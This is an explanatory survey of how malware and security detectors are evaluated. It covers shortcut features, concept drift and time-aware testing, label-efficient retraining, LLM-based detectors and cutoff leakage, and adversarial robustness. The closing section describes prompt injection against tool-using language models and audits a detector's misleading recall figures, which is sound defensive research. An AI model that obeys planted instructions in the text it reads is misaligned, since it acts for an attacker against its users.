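A developer may reply that a detector should use any pattern that works. If some app stores really do carry more malware, the store is useful evidence, and discarding it would make the detector worse. Arp and colleagues accept that a correlation can be spurious in one setting and valid in another. They recommend defining the detector's purpose in advance and then checking whether the patterns it has learned fit that purpose. Wang and colleagues also object to removing every suspect field. They suggest replacing absolute values with relative ones in fields such as timestamps, which can keep useful timing information while removing the recording date.

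A detector can reasonably use an app's store as evidence, but the test score is still misleading. In the dataset that combined Google Play apps with Chinese malware, every app from a Chinese store was malicious. Real Chinese stores also carry benign apps, so the dataset greatly exaggerated how well the store predicts malware. A developer who wants to use the store as evidence needs benign apps from the same stores in the test set, to measure how many the detector would flag.

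Other shortcuts can't be defended in this way. Most of the attacks in Roy and Minu's data come from the address 192.168.8.120, which is in a range that private networks everywhere reuse, so on another network it could belong to a harmless device such as a printer. The dates of the recorded attacks won't recur, so they can't help a model detect new ones. The programmers' templates are harder to judge. They help identify contestants who have no reason to hide, but a programmer who wants to stay anonymous can delete the unused code in a few minutes.

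## Does a test score hold up as software and attacks change?

Even a detector that has learned real signs of malware can get worse after release, because software and attacks keep changing. A difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift. If x is a file's features and y is its label, malicious or benign, the distribution of (x, y) can change over time in three ways.

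The distribution of inputs, P(x), may change while any given set of features remains as strong a sign of malware as before. For example, when Google adds functions to Android, both benign and malicious apps start calling them, but an older detector was not trained on those calls.

The base rate, P(y), may change while malware and benign apps each look the same as before. If an app store starts screening uploads and the share of malware falls from 10% to 1%, a detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same but its precision drops.

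The relation between inputs and labels, P(y|x), may also change, which is concept drift in the strict sense. *McNdroid* describes a recent case. Conventional banking malware draws a fake login screen over the bank's app, but recent versions of the GodFather malware run the real app inside a virtual environment that the attacker controls and intercept what the user types. A detector that had learned to treat a genuine bank screen as a sign of safety would now be wrong.

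These changes usually happen together, and security papers tend to use "concept drift" for any decline in performance over time. But the fix depends on which change occurred. A new base rate may need only a new threshold, while a changed relation between inputs and labels needs newly labeled examples.

### How a random split trains on the future

Much of the change in malware comes from turnover among families. In the *McNdroid* data, the Dowgin family fell from 11,824 apps in 2014 to 32 in 2017, while the Dnotua family grew from 5 to 3,547. A detector built at the end of 2014 would have had almost no examples of Dnotua to learn from.

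A random split hides this problem. Suppose a dataset covers 2014 to 2018 and a researcher runs ten-fold cross-validation on it. Even if a family has only two samples, they land in different folds about 90% of the time, so the model usually trains on one before it is tested on the other. With 20 samples, a test case almost always has relatives in the training data. Some of those relatives may be newer than the test case, so the model learns from apps that did not exist when the test case appeared. In real use, the training data contains no samples of a new family until someone finds and labels one.

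Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. Within each test period, such as a month, the benign and malicious files must come from the same span of time.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in the real world.

Without the second rule, the malware could be older than the benign apps, and a model could separate the two by whether they call recent Android functions. For the third rule, the researchers chose 10% malware after finding estimates for Android ranging from 6% to 18.8%. This rule applies only to the test set, so developers may train on whatever mix works best.

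### Measuring decay with AUT

A detector that ages has no single score, so the researchers measure performance separately for each month and then take the area under the resulting curve. They call this AUT, for "area under time". If P(k) is the score in month k, such as F1, and there are N months, then

AUT(P, N) = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [P(k) + P(k + 1)]/2

Suppose a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 in four successive months. The averages of each pair of neighboring months are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.5, which add up to 1.8. Dividing by three gives an AUT of 0.60. A perfect detector would score 1.

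This number does not always reflect the order of the months. A detector with successive F1 scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 would also have an AUT of 0.60, though most buyers would prefer it. AUT also has the faults of the measure used to calculate it, so an AUT based on F1 still depends on the base rate and the threshold.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the original study, applied the method to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They trained on 2014 and tested on the next four years. One detector was Drebin, a linear classifier, and the other was DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. The table shows F1 when 10% of the training apps were malware:

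| Test design | Drebin, 10% malware in test | Drebin, 90% malware in test | DeepDrebin, 10% malware in test | DeepDrebin, 90% malware in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Test on both past and future apps | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Training first, matching periods | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

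Ignoring time order inflated the scores most, raising Drebin's F1 from 0.47 to 0.85 and DeepDrebin's from 0.36 to 0.84. When time order was respected, testing on 90% malware instead of 10% raised F1 by only 0.06 for Drebin and 0.03 for DeepDrebin. But cross-validation, which ignores time order, gave both detectors an F1 of 0.98 when 90% of the apps in both the training and test sets were malware.

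Mismatched periods had no consistent effect on Drebin's F1. They lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 here, but raised it from 0.58 to 0.77 in the original study of 129,728 apps. A researcher who breaks the second rule therefore can't assume that the true score is lower than the measured one, and can't correct for the error afterwards.

The decay was also uneven. Drebin's AUT was 0.75 in the first three months of the test, fell to 0.31 in months 25 to 27, rose to 0.55 in months 43 to 45, and dropped to 0.14 in the last three. DeepDrebin, a neural network, was ahead in the second year, but over all 48 months it scored 0.49 and Drebin scored 0.50. The original study tested on only two years and had suggested that deep learning aged better. Kan and colleagues withdrew that conclusion after testing on two more years of data.

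Other kinds of file may change more slowly. A Windows detector trained on the first three months of 2017 had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months, and a PDF detector had 0.97 over ten weeks. Ten weeks may be too short for much drift to appear. The Windows result is also hard to interpret. F1 fell after January 2018, partly because the 2018 files were deliberately chosen to include more evasive malware.

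### Twelve years of Android apps

*McNdroid* extends the test to 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015, for which there was too little data. The researchers trained on 2013 apps and tested on later ones without retraining. These are the results for a set of boosted decision trees that used static features, meaning those read from the app without running it:

| Test apps | F1 | ROC-AUC |
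|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 91.6% ± 5.5 | 98.4% ± 1.2 |
| 2016–2017 | 40.3% ± 31.8 | 82.3% ± 11.0 |
| 2018–2025 | 35.7% ± 24.3 | 84.0% ± 12.8 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across years and repeated runs. They are so large that the averages are a poor guide to any particular year, and the small differences between the last two rows are not meaningful.

F1 fell by more than half, while ROC-AUC fell by about 15 percentage points. One possible reason is that the model still ranked apps fairly well but its scores had shifted, so the old threshold was no longer suitable. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) reports a case of this with Windows files from a source and period that the detector had not seen. The ranking carried over, but thresholds set on malware from the original source missed about half of the malware from the new one. The remedy was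 to set a new threshold on files from the new source, without changing the model.

The two averages can't show how much of the *McNdroid* result this explains, because F1 also depends on the share of apps that are malware. That share was 40% in 2013, between 43% and 62% from 2018 to 2022, and only about 1% in 2024 and 2025. A detector with a constant recall of 90% and a constant false positive rate of 6% has an F1 of 0.90 when 40% of apps are malicious, but 0.28 when 1.3% are. The drop in malware share must therefore account for some of the low F1 in the last row. But the shares in 2016 and 2017, 44% and 29%, were too close to the 2013 figure to explain a fall in F1 to 40.3%.

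The ranking had also become much worse. ROC-AUC fell from 98.4% to 82.3%, which means that the share of malicious-benign pairs in the wrong order rose from 1.6% to 17.7%, and a new threshold cannot correct that order. An ROC-AUC of 84% also doesn't guarantee that any threshold would give useful recall at a false positive rate that users would tolerate. To find out, a tester would need to label a sample from each year, reset the threshold on part of it, and measure recall at a fixed low false positive rate on the rest.

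The dataset also shows that benign apps change over time. In features describing which functions call which others, they moved further from their 2013 distribution than malware did. A detector can therefore start raising more false alarms because ordinary developers have changed how they write apps.

Falling agreement between classifiers is a warning sign that can be measured without labels. The researchers trained three classifiers on different views of the same apps: static features, behavior when the app runs, and the structure of function calls. Their agreement fell from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77 in 2014 to below zero in 2024, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A security team could track this agreement every month, but it would not show which classifier was wrong. Combining the views helped somewhat. The best combination for the boosted trees had an F1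 of 47.9% on the 2018–2025 apps, compared with 35.7% for static features alone.

### When two careful datasets disagree

The three TESSERACT rules leave researchers many choices about how to build a dataset. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared two Android datasets that follow the rules, APIGraph and Transcendent. They restricted both to 2014–2018 and ran the same five detectors on each. All five scored consistently higher on APIGraph. To explain the gap, the researchers identified five choices that affect the result.

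Testing a model over time first requires choosing how to date each app. Many researchers use the date stored in the program file, but attackers can change it, and Android development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. Old malware also reappears years later. Two versions of the Transcendent dataset, rebuilt from the same app archive as it stood in 2019 and in 2025, contained different mixes of malware families, although both covered 2014–2018. The date an app was first submitted to VirusTotal is also unreliable. For Google Play malware from 2023, these dates matched the actual upload dates no better than randomly assigned later dates did. Chow and colleagues recommend using the store's own upload dates to model what a store contained at a given time.

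The year of the split also matters, which they call "temporal luck". On Transcendent, they trained each detector on one year and tested it on the next:

| Detector | 2014 to 2015 | 2015 to 2016 | 2016 to 2017 | 2017 to 2018 | Mean AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

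A researcher who tested only on 2018 would pick MalScan, which was the worst of these three in every other year. Chow and colleagues therefore propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over several successive splits. With only four splits, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, but the yearly figures are still informative.

App stores had the largest effect. Drebin's F1 was 0.78 when it trained and tested on Google Play apps, and 0.27 when it trained on Google Play and tested on other stores. When the benign apps came from one group of stores and the malware from the other, F1 rose to 0.90. When the researchers swapped the two groups in the test set, F1 fell to 0.08. The model was again relying on the store shortcut, and it misclassified nearly all the apps that either were malware or were flagged as malware. These tests used random samples from each store group, not split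 by time, so the drop between stores is separate from the effect of aging.

The other two choices are the number of antivirus detections that count as malware and the size of the dataset. Lowering the required detections from 15 to 2 adds malware that fewer engines recognize. On a rebuilt APIGraph dataset, this reduced the best detector's AUT from 0.84 to 0.77, but on Transcendent the threshold made no clear difference. The researchers estimated that a dataset with 10% malware needs at least 196,450 apps to represent Google Play from 2021 to 2023. Drebin's mean AUT on such datasets was only 0.43.

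Chow and colleagues also checked 42 existing datasets and found that 40 broke at least three of their recommendations. Several of the recommendations were new, so this is a milder criticism than it sounds. The TESSERACT and Transcendent datasets were among the best, though the Transcendent dataset was one of the two that prompted the investigation. Chow and colleagues also doubt the 10% malware share, which dates from 2019 and does not hold in every month of their source archive, but they keep it, mainly so that datasets remain comparable.

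### Retraining, selective labeling and abstention

The obvious way to fix an aging detector is to retrain it on new files, but someone has to label them. Kan and colleagues compared three approaches over the 48 test months of their Android data.

In full retraining, the developer labels every new app each month and adds it to the training set. In selective labeling, usually called active learning, an analyst labels only the apps the model is least certain about, such as those with scores nearest the threshold. In the third approach, the detector can abstain. It compares each new app with known examples of the class it is about to predict and, if the app differs too much from them, sets it aside for a person to check.

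| Remedy | Apps labeled | Apps set aside (Drebin / DeepDrebin) | Drebin, AUT of F1 | DeepDrebin, AUT of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.489 |
| Label 1% a month | 1,993 | 0 | 0.632 | 0.651 |
| Label 10% a month | 20,127 | 0 | 0.705 | 0.753 |
| Label 25% a month | 50,355 | 0 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Abstain | 0 | 29,391 / 35,127 | 0.537 | 0.613 |

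Labeling 1% of the apps gave nearly half the benefit of labeling all of them. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labeling 1% takes about 25 days of work over four years, while labeling everything takes about 2,500 days, which is longer than the four years.

Abstention takes more work than the table suggests. It needs no labels for training, but people still have to examine the apps set aside. For Drebin, that meant examining nearly 15 times as many apps as the 1% option required, for a smaller gain. The abstention score also covers only the apps that the detector still classified. Abstention did better in the first two years, when DeepDrebin scored 0.779 with abstention and 0.775 with 25% labeling. In practice, a team could also retrain on the apps it had checked, a benefit that this comparison leaves out.

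Changing the share of malware in the training data requires no additional labels, and it raised DeepDrebin's AUT to 0.534. Drebin's AUT rose by only 0.01, although its behavior changed substantially. Over the four years, the retuned detector missed 2,842 fewer malicious apps but raised 8,852 more false alarms.

*McNdroid* tested two methods of choosing which apps to label, with 50 to 400 labels a month. On static features, the better method, by Chen and colleagues, had an F1 of 62% on the 2018–2025 apps with 50 labels a month, 70% with 200 and 71% with 400. The other method, CADE, reached only 21% with 400. Fifty labels chosen by the better method were therefore far more useful than 400 chosen by CADE, and going from 200 to 400 with the better method added only one percentage point. At 80 files a day, 200 labels take two and a half days a month, which many security teams could manage.

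These simulations are probably somewhat optimistic. They treat each label as correct as soon as the analyst supplies it, and Kan and colleagues used antivirus verdicts that had had time to settle. A team that retrains every month has to rely on verdicts that may still change. Selecting only uncertain cases for labeling can also miss a new malware family if the model misclassifies it with high confidence.

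### Do language-model agents age more slowly?

Several teams have proposed detectors that use a large language model's general knowledge of malicious behavior instead of statistical patterns learned from labeled apps. *Moirae* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026) runs each Android app in an emulator for two minutes and collects screenshots, the sequence of screens and actions, and the system functions the app calls. Three agents each examine one kind of evidence, and a fourth gives the verdict. The researchers did not fine-tune any of the models for the task.

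On apps from 2017 to 2021, the system's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%. The baseline detectors, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, became less accurate. The accuracy of the strongest, CL-Malware, fell from 92.5% in 2017 to 61.5% in 2021.

The agents' accuracy stayed steady even though their recall had fallen to about 77% by 2021. The researchers attribute the drop to malicious behavior that did not start during the two minutes of observation.

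The overall comparison with CL-Malware also has a base-rate problem, because the two tests contained different shares of malware. On the 2017–2021 apps, the agents had higher accuracy (89.2% against 84.9%) but a lower F1 (79.6% against 85.1%). The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that malware made up about 25% of the agents' test and 50% of CL-Malware's, and that the false positive rates were about 9% and 16%. If half the apps had been malicious in both tests, the agents' accuracy and F1 would both have been about 87%, roughly two points ahead of CL-Malware on each measure.

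CL-Malware is the same method by Chen and colleagues that did well in *McNdroid* when it received new labels every month. Here its training data ended in 2016, so the agents beat a detector that nobody had updated for up to five years. That is a much weaker result than beating one in normal use.

The baselines could not have learned from apps released after 2016, but developers train current language models on text from well after 2021, very likely including published reports on the malware of that period. The agents may therefore have had knowledge from the future, which the first TESSERACT rule forbids. Zeng and colleagues do not report checking the models' training cutoffs against the dates of the apps. The models may not have memorized the answers, since they saw screenshots and lists of function calls, which are harder to match to a report than a file name would be. But a model that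 has read how malware worked in 2020 is well prepared for apps from 2020, so its score on them is weak evidence of how well it would do on apps that appear after its training ended.

Evertz and colleagues advise using only test data from after a model's cutoff where possible, and otherwise probing the model for memorized material. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) shows why comparing scores from before and after the cutoff may not reveal whether test data leaked into training. Scores can fall after the cutoff without any leakage, because the model legitimately knows more about recent events than about later ones. For malware, real drift would also lower scores. Steady scores don't prove that the test was clean either, since scores on questions written or reworded by a language model can show no decline even when the tested model has seen the underlying material.

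In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to detect Windows malware. The model read logs of what 4,307 malicious files did when run in isolation, and wrote detection rules from them. The researchers kept 8,648 of the 13,998 rules, discarding any that matched a benign training file or failed other checks. Their full system takes a majority vote among these rules, a conventional static detector and the language model's own classification. Over a year of files from 2019 and 2020, the full system's F1 stayed at 0.975, while the static detector's fell from 0.975 to 0.91.

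That period is also well before the language model's cutoff, so its rules too may reflect later knowledge of the malware in the test. Checking the rules against benign files was important because the language model, when judging 1,000 logs directly, found 96% of the malware but wrongly flagged 8.8% of the benign files, far too many for everyday use.

Cost may decide where such systems are practical. Moirae typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) per app. *MARD* (Zeng, Xian and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system from an overlapping team that examines an app's code for less than $0.10. At $0.10 per file, examining the approximately 1.8 million files that VirusTotal processes each day would cost $180,000. It would cost less to use an agent only as a second check on the few files that a cheaper detector flags as unfamiliar. The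 agent would then do some of the checking that abstention now leaves to people.

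## What does accuracy say once an attacker chooses the inputs?

Malware changes over time even when nobody is trying to defeat a particular detector. An attacker who is trying to defeat one can search for inputs it misclassifies, and the detector's accuracy on a test set poorly predicts how long that search will take.

Accuracy is an average over cases drawn at random. Let f(x) be the model's verdict on an input x, and y the correct label. Then

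average error = P(f(x) ≠ y)

and accuracy is 1 minus this. An attacker does not draw at random. Let A(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker could submit in place of x, including x itself. Then

worst-case error = P(f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in A(x))

Robust accuracy, which is 1 minus the worst-case error, is the share of cases that the model gets right whichever version the attacker submits. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because A(x) includes x, but it can be far lower.

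The set A(x) depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A robust accuracy figure can't be interpreted without a threat model, because a larger A(x) can lower the figure but never raise it. The formula also assumes that y is still the correct label for every input in A(x). That assumption fails if someone alters a photograph of a dog until it shows a cat, because the correct label is then "cat".

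### What a 2% miss rate offers an attacker

Suppose a detector catches 98% of the malware in a test. An attacker submits 100 variants of a malicious program, and each has an independent 2% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The attacker needs 50 attempts on average to find a variant that the detector misses, and can then send that variant to every victim. The detector will miss every copy, so its recall on this attack is zero, even though its recall on the test set is still 98%.

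| Recall | Passed at least once in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

The independence assumption is doubtful because variants of one program resemble each other, so a detector that catches one will probably catch many of the rest. In the extreme case, the detector passes every variant of 2% of programs and no variant of the others, and 100 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. But an attacker who learns something from each rejection can do better than chance. The 87% figure therefore illustrates how quickly small chances add up, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

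A defender can reduce the harm from these attacks in ways that a test set doesn't measure. If the system locks an account after ten rejected uploads, the attacker's chance of success in this example falls to 18%, though this limit does nothing against an attacker who has a private copy of the detector. Once someone reports a successful variant and the developer retrains the model, the attacker has to search again, so the harm depends on how long the report and the retraining take.

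### Testing against a simulated attacker

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; journal version 2014) sets out a general procedure for measuring, before deployment, how a classifier performs under attack. Cross-validation can't measure this because none of its folds contains inputs designed in response to the finished classifier.

The developer starts by describing the attacker:

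- The goal may be to get malicious inputs accepted, to make the system reject legitimate users, or to extract private information. The attacker may care about one particular input or about as many as possible.
- Knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the model's parameters, and any feedback from the running system.
- Capability covers whether the attacker can alter only the inputs to the finished model or its training data too, how many cases of each class the attacker controls, and which features can change and by how much.

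The developer then works out what such an attacker would do and builds data to match. Within each class y, the data become a mixture of altered and unaltered cases:

p(x | y) = p(x | y, altered) × P(altered | y) + p(x | y, unaltered) × P(unaltered | y)

The developer simulates the cases an attacker alters, keeps the original data's distribution for the rest, and scores the model as usual. The developer then repeats the test with stronger attacks and plots performance against attack strength. The ordinary test score is the point on this curve where attack strength is zero.

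Biggio and colleagues used the procedure to choose a spam filter. They compared eight candidates, made by combining two kinds of linear classifier with feature sets of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. They trained each on 10,000 emails, tested it on the next 10,000 in time order, and measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 10%. All eight did about equally well on unaltered email, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer any of them.

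The simulated attacker knew everything about the filter and could change up to a fixed number of words in each spam message. The eight scores diverged as that number rose. Logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength, but it only failed more slowly than the others, and all eight scores fell to zero by the time the attacker could change 30 to 50 words. The researchers altered the filter's input data instead of real messages, and a message with 50 altered words might no longer work as an advertisement.

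Their second example was a system that checks identity by combining a face score with a fingerprint score. An impostor could often fool it by faking only one of the two, although many designers believed that the combination was safer than either alone because an impostor would have to fake both. At a threshold that accepts 90% of genuine users, the system accepted 0.1% of impostors in the ordinary test. That rate rose to 10% when every impostor had a perfect copy of the user's face, and to about 70% when every impostor had a perfect copy of the fingerprint. These figures are pessimistic because, as the researchers acknowledge, real copies are seldom perfect.

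In a third example, the attacker supplied some of the training data. Two settings of an intrusion detector did almost equally well in the ordinary test. The one slightly ahead fell behind once the attacker had contributed about 1% of the training traffic, while the other barely changed until the attacker's share passed 30%. A designer who looked only at the ordinary score would have picked the fragile setting for a very small gain.

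### Robust accuracy in image recognition

Researchers have studied worst-case error most thoroughly in image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that changes too small for people to notice could make an accurate neural network misclassify an image. The usual threat model for CIFAR-10 images now lets the attacker change each pixel's colour values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a standard network with an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered images and a robust accuracy of 0%, meaning that for every test image, some allowed change made the network wrong.

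Testers can't try every allowed change to an image, so they run a collection of strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly under all of them. This search can miss a successful change but can't invent one, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. An ordinary test score, by contrast, can err in either direction by chance. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new test with an established suite, for attackers who may change only a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, the new test found errors in 455 cases where the suite had found none, and the suite found errors in 263 cases that the new test had missed, so either one alone would have overstated robust accuracy.

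In 2020, Croce and Hein retested 49 published defences against attacker-chosen inputs, using a standard suite of attacks called AutoAttack. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight. Some defences had made the usual attacks harder to run without making the model's predictions more stable. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), repeated failures like these made researchers sceptical of new defences in general.

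Researchers responded with adaptive evaluation, in which the tester studies a particular defence and designs an attack to disprove its claims. The term is sometimes used more loosely. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) criticises the developers of one defence, Sabre, for using it to describe running a fixed set of attacks and reporting the lowest score. A fixed set, however large, can't be adapted to the defence under test.

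Adaptive tests can also support a defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and rebuild each image before classifying it. One did well in the ordinary tests, but its robust accuracy collapsed under tests designed for it. The robust accuracy of two others, which rebuild more realistic images, fell only a little.

The public leaderboard *RobustBench* scores every model with AutoAttack so that the results are comparable, and it invites adaptive tests from outsiders in case developers tune their defences to the suite. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the leaderboard's 186 models and compared them with standard models trained without any defence. These are the most robust models for three image collections:

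| Images | Allowed change per colour value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Accuracy of the best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The best CIFAR-10 model therefore misclassifies 6% of unaltered images, and an attacker with very limited powers can raise that to at least 25%. Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. On average, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate than standard models of the same design on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is approximate because Bunzel often had to substitute a similar design, but the gap was nearly the same, 7.9 points, for models with an exact match.

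The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports higher accuracy, 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and 50.4% on CIFAR-100, for a model that includes randomness in its computation. The best earlier result for a randomised defence on CIFAR-10 was 71.3%. Randomised models need a different version of the suite, which averages over repeated runs, so the 76.6% is not strictly comparable with the leaderboard's 75.3%.

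Some comparisons also rest on few images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports figures for ImageNet models on a common sample of 1,000 images. At a robust accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, and any weakness in the attacks adds further error.

Salvatore and colleagues think the difficulty is geometric. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. They estimate that the images a standard network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat" vary in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with roughly 20 for real cat photographs. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a small change to any photograph of a dog is enough to make the network confidently call it a cat. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust. This is a correlation, but it fits their observation that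 even the best networks are far less robust than human vision.

### Why altered malware has to work

The threat model for images doesn't carry over to malware. A picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat after every pixel has changed slightly, but changing every byte of a program slightly would almost certainly break it. An altered file that no longer runs is harmless, so a detector that passes it has made no mistake. A test that still labels such files as malware counts correct verdicts as missed attacks.

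Researchers test detectors against such attackers in two ways. In a feature-space test, they change the list of features that the detector receives, subject to rules about what a real file could contain. This is quick and can simulate a very strong attacker, but a file with exactly those features may be impossible to build. In a problem-space test, they change the file itself and keep its behaviour intact. The results are more realistic, but each case takes more work, and the tester may overlook changes that a real attacker would find.

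### The 2025 Android robustness competition

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a research network, organised a competition for Android malware detectors at a 2025 conference on secure machine learning. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the rules and their winning entry in *DeepTrust*. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017–2019, one in ten of them malicious. The organisers tested robustness on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020–2022.

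To qualify, a detector had to flag no more than 1% of the benign apps. The organisers then ranked the qualifiers by recall on altered malware. In the first track, the simulated attacker knew which of 1,461,078 yes-or-no features the detectors could use. It could make unlimited attempts and see the detector's score for each, but could change at most 25, 50 or 100 features per app. In the second track, the attacker knew neither the model nor its features and altered working apps, changing at most 100 features. A third track measured how detection performance declined over time without any attack.

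| Detector | False positive rate | Recall, unaltered | 25 features changed | 50 changed | 100 changed | 100 changed in a working app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

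Drebin, the linear classifier that held up about as well as a neural network in the tests over time, had the second-highest recall on unaltered malware. With 25 features changed, it caught six of the 1,250 malicious apps. SecSVM is also linear, but its training spreads the weight over many features so that no small group of them determines the classification. This lowered recall on unaltered malware by two percentage points but made the detector much harder to evade.

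Accuracy would have hidden nearly all of this. On the 6,250 unaltered test apps, accuracy works out to 95.2% for Drebin and 94.9% for DeepTrust. When the attacker changes 100 features, Drebin catches no malware, but its accuracy is still 79.7%.

DeepTrust passes each app through a sequence of neural networks. If the first network classifies the app as malicious with high confidence, DeepTrust accepts that result. Otherwise it may use the result of a second network, trained differently, or else fall back on the first network's score. Both networks were trained partly on altered apps. In the hardest setting, DeepTrust's recall was 19.9%. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues correctly describe this as a 266% improvement over the runner-up, but DeepTrust still missed about four in five malicious apps.

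The limit on false positives prevented entrants from gaining robustness simply by flagging more apps of every kind. One of DeepTrust's own networks, used alone, caught 47.0% of the malware with 25 features changed, more than the full system did, but it would not have qualified because it also flagged 1.7% of benign apps. The full DeepTrust system flagged 49 of the 5,000 benign apps. With so few errors, the 95% interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.7% to 1.3%, so the true rate may be above the limit.

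The ranking also depends on the threat model. C-PCT, a method for updating a neural network as new data arrive, was far behind SecSVM in the first track when 100 features were changed, but far ahead of it in the second. DeepTrust's result in the second track looks even better, a loss of less than one percentage point, but it is not part of the official ranking because DeepTrust did not compete in that track.

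The organisers ran a standard attack on every entry, so neither track is an adaptive evaluation of DeepTrust. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues had also tuned their networks on validation data altered in the same way, with the same limits of 25, 50 and 100 features. They attribute part of the system's strength to the attacker's uncertainty about which network produced the verdict, but an attacker who had read their paper would know how the sequence works and could plan for it. The recall figures are therefore upper limits, like robust accuracy for images.

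### Detectors of hostile instructions

Language models that read web pages, emails or the output of other programs can encounter instructions that an attacker has planted there, a problem called prompt injection. Developers try to catch such text with detectors and publish the detectors' recall and false positive rates. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited a detector they had built to check how much such figures mean. The detector screens text for models that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools.

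Their system gives one of three answers: allow, send to a person for review, or block. To calculate recall, someone has to decide whether a review counts as a detection. For a single run on 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were malicious, the choice gave these results:

| What counts as a detection | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or sent for review | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| Blocked only | 0.80% | 1.51% |

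A developer could truthfully quote the recall from the first row or the false positive rate from the second, but neither row shows that the system sent 68.5% of all the texts to a person. When the researchers added a language model to check some of the doubtful cases, it moved 1,492 texts from review to blocked. This cut the number of texts for people to read by almost half, but the figures in the first row did not change.

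The test data made the system look better than it was. About two-thirds of the texts were made by placing another text inside one of five fixed templates. Four templates appeared only in malicious texts and one only in benign texts, so the template was enough to determine the label. A rule that checked only for the four malicious templates had a recall of 72.8% with no false positives. A set of 93 hand-written patterns did worse, with a recall of 61.1% and a false positive rate of 6.1%.

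Many texts appeared in the data both with and without a template, so the researchers could compare the two. The full system flagged 21.2% of benign texts on their own and 3.2% of the same texts inside the template. For malicious texts, the share flagged was 86.0% without the template and 98.0% with it. On the 1,255 distinct texts without templates, the system's recall was 85.8% and its false positive rate was 21.1%, much worse than the headline figures. Even these results may overstate its performance, since its developers had used the same collection to set its thresholds.

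The audit also found that the system had not worked as described. Of the 51 texts it blocked before the researchers added the language model, 24 were among the first 48 in the run, because the thresholds changed after a warm-up period. The other 27 were blocked by a component that was meant to check a tool's replies but was reading the start of the incoming text instead. Of those 27, 23 were harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password, so the 1.51% false positive rate measured a misplaced component.

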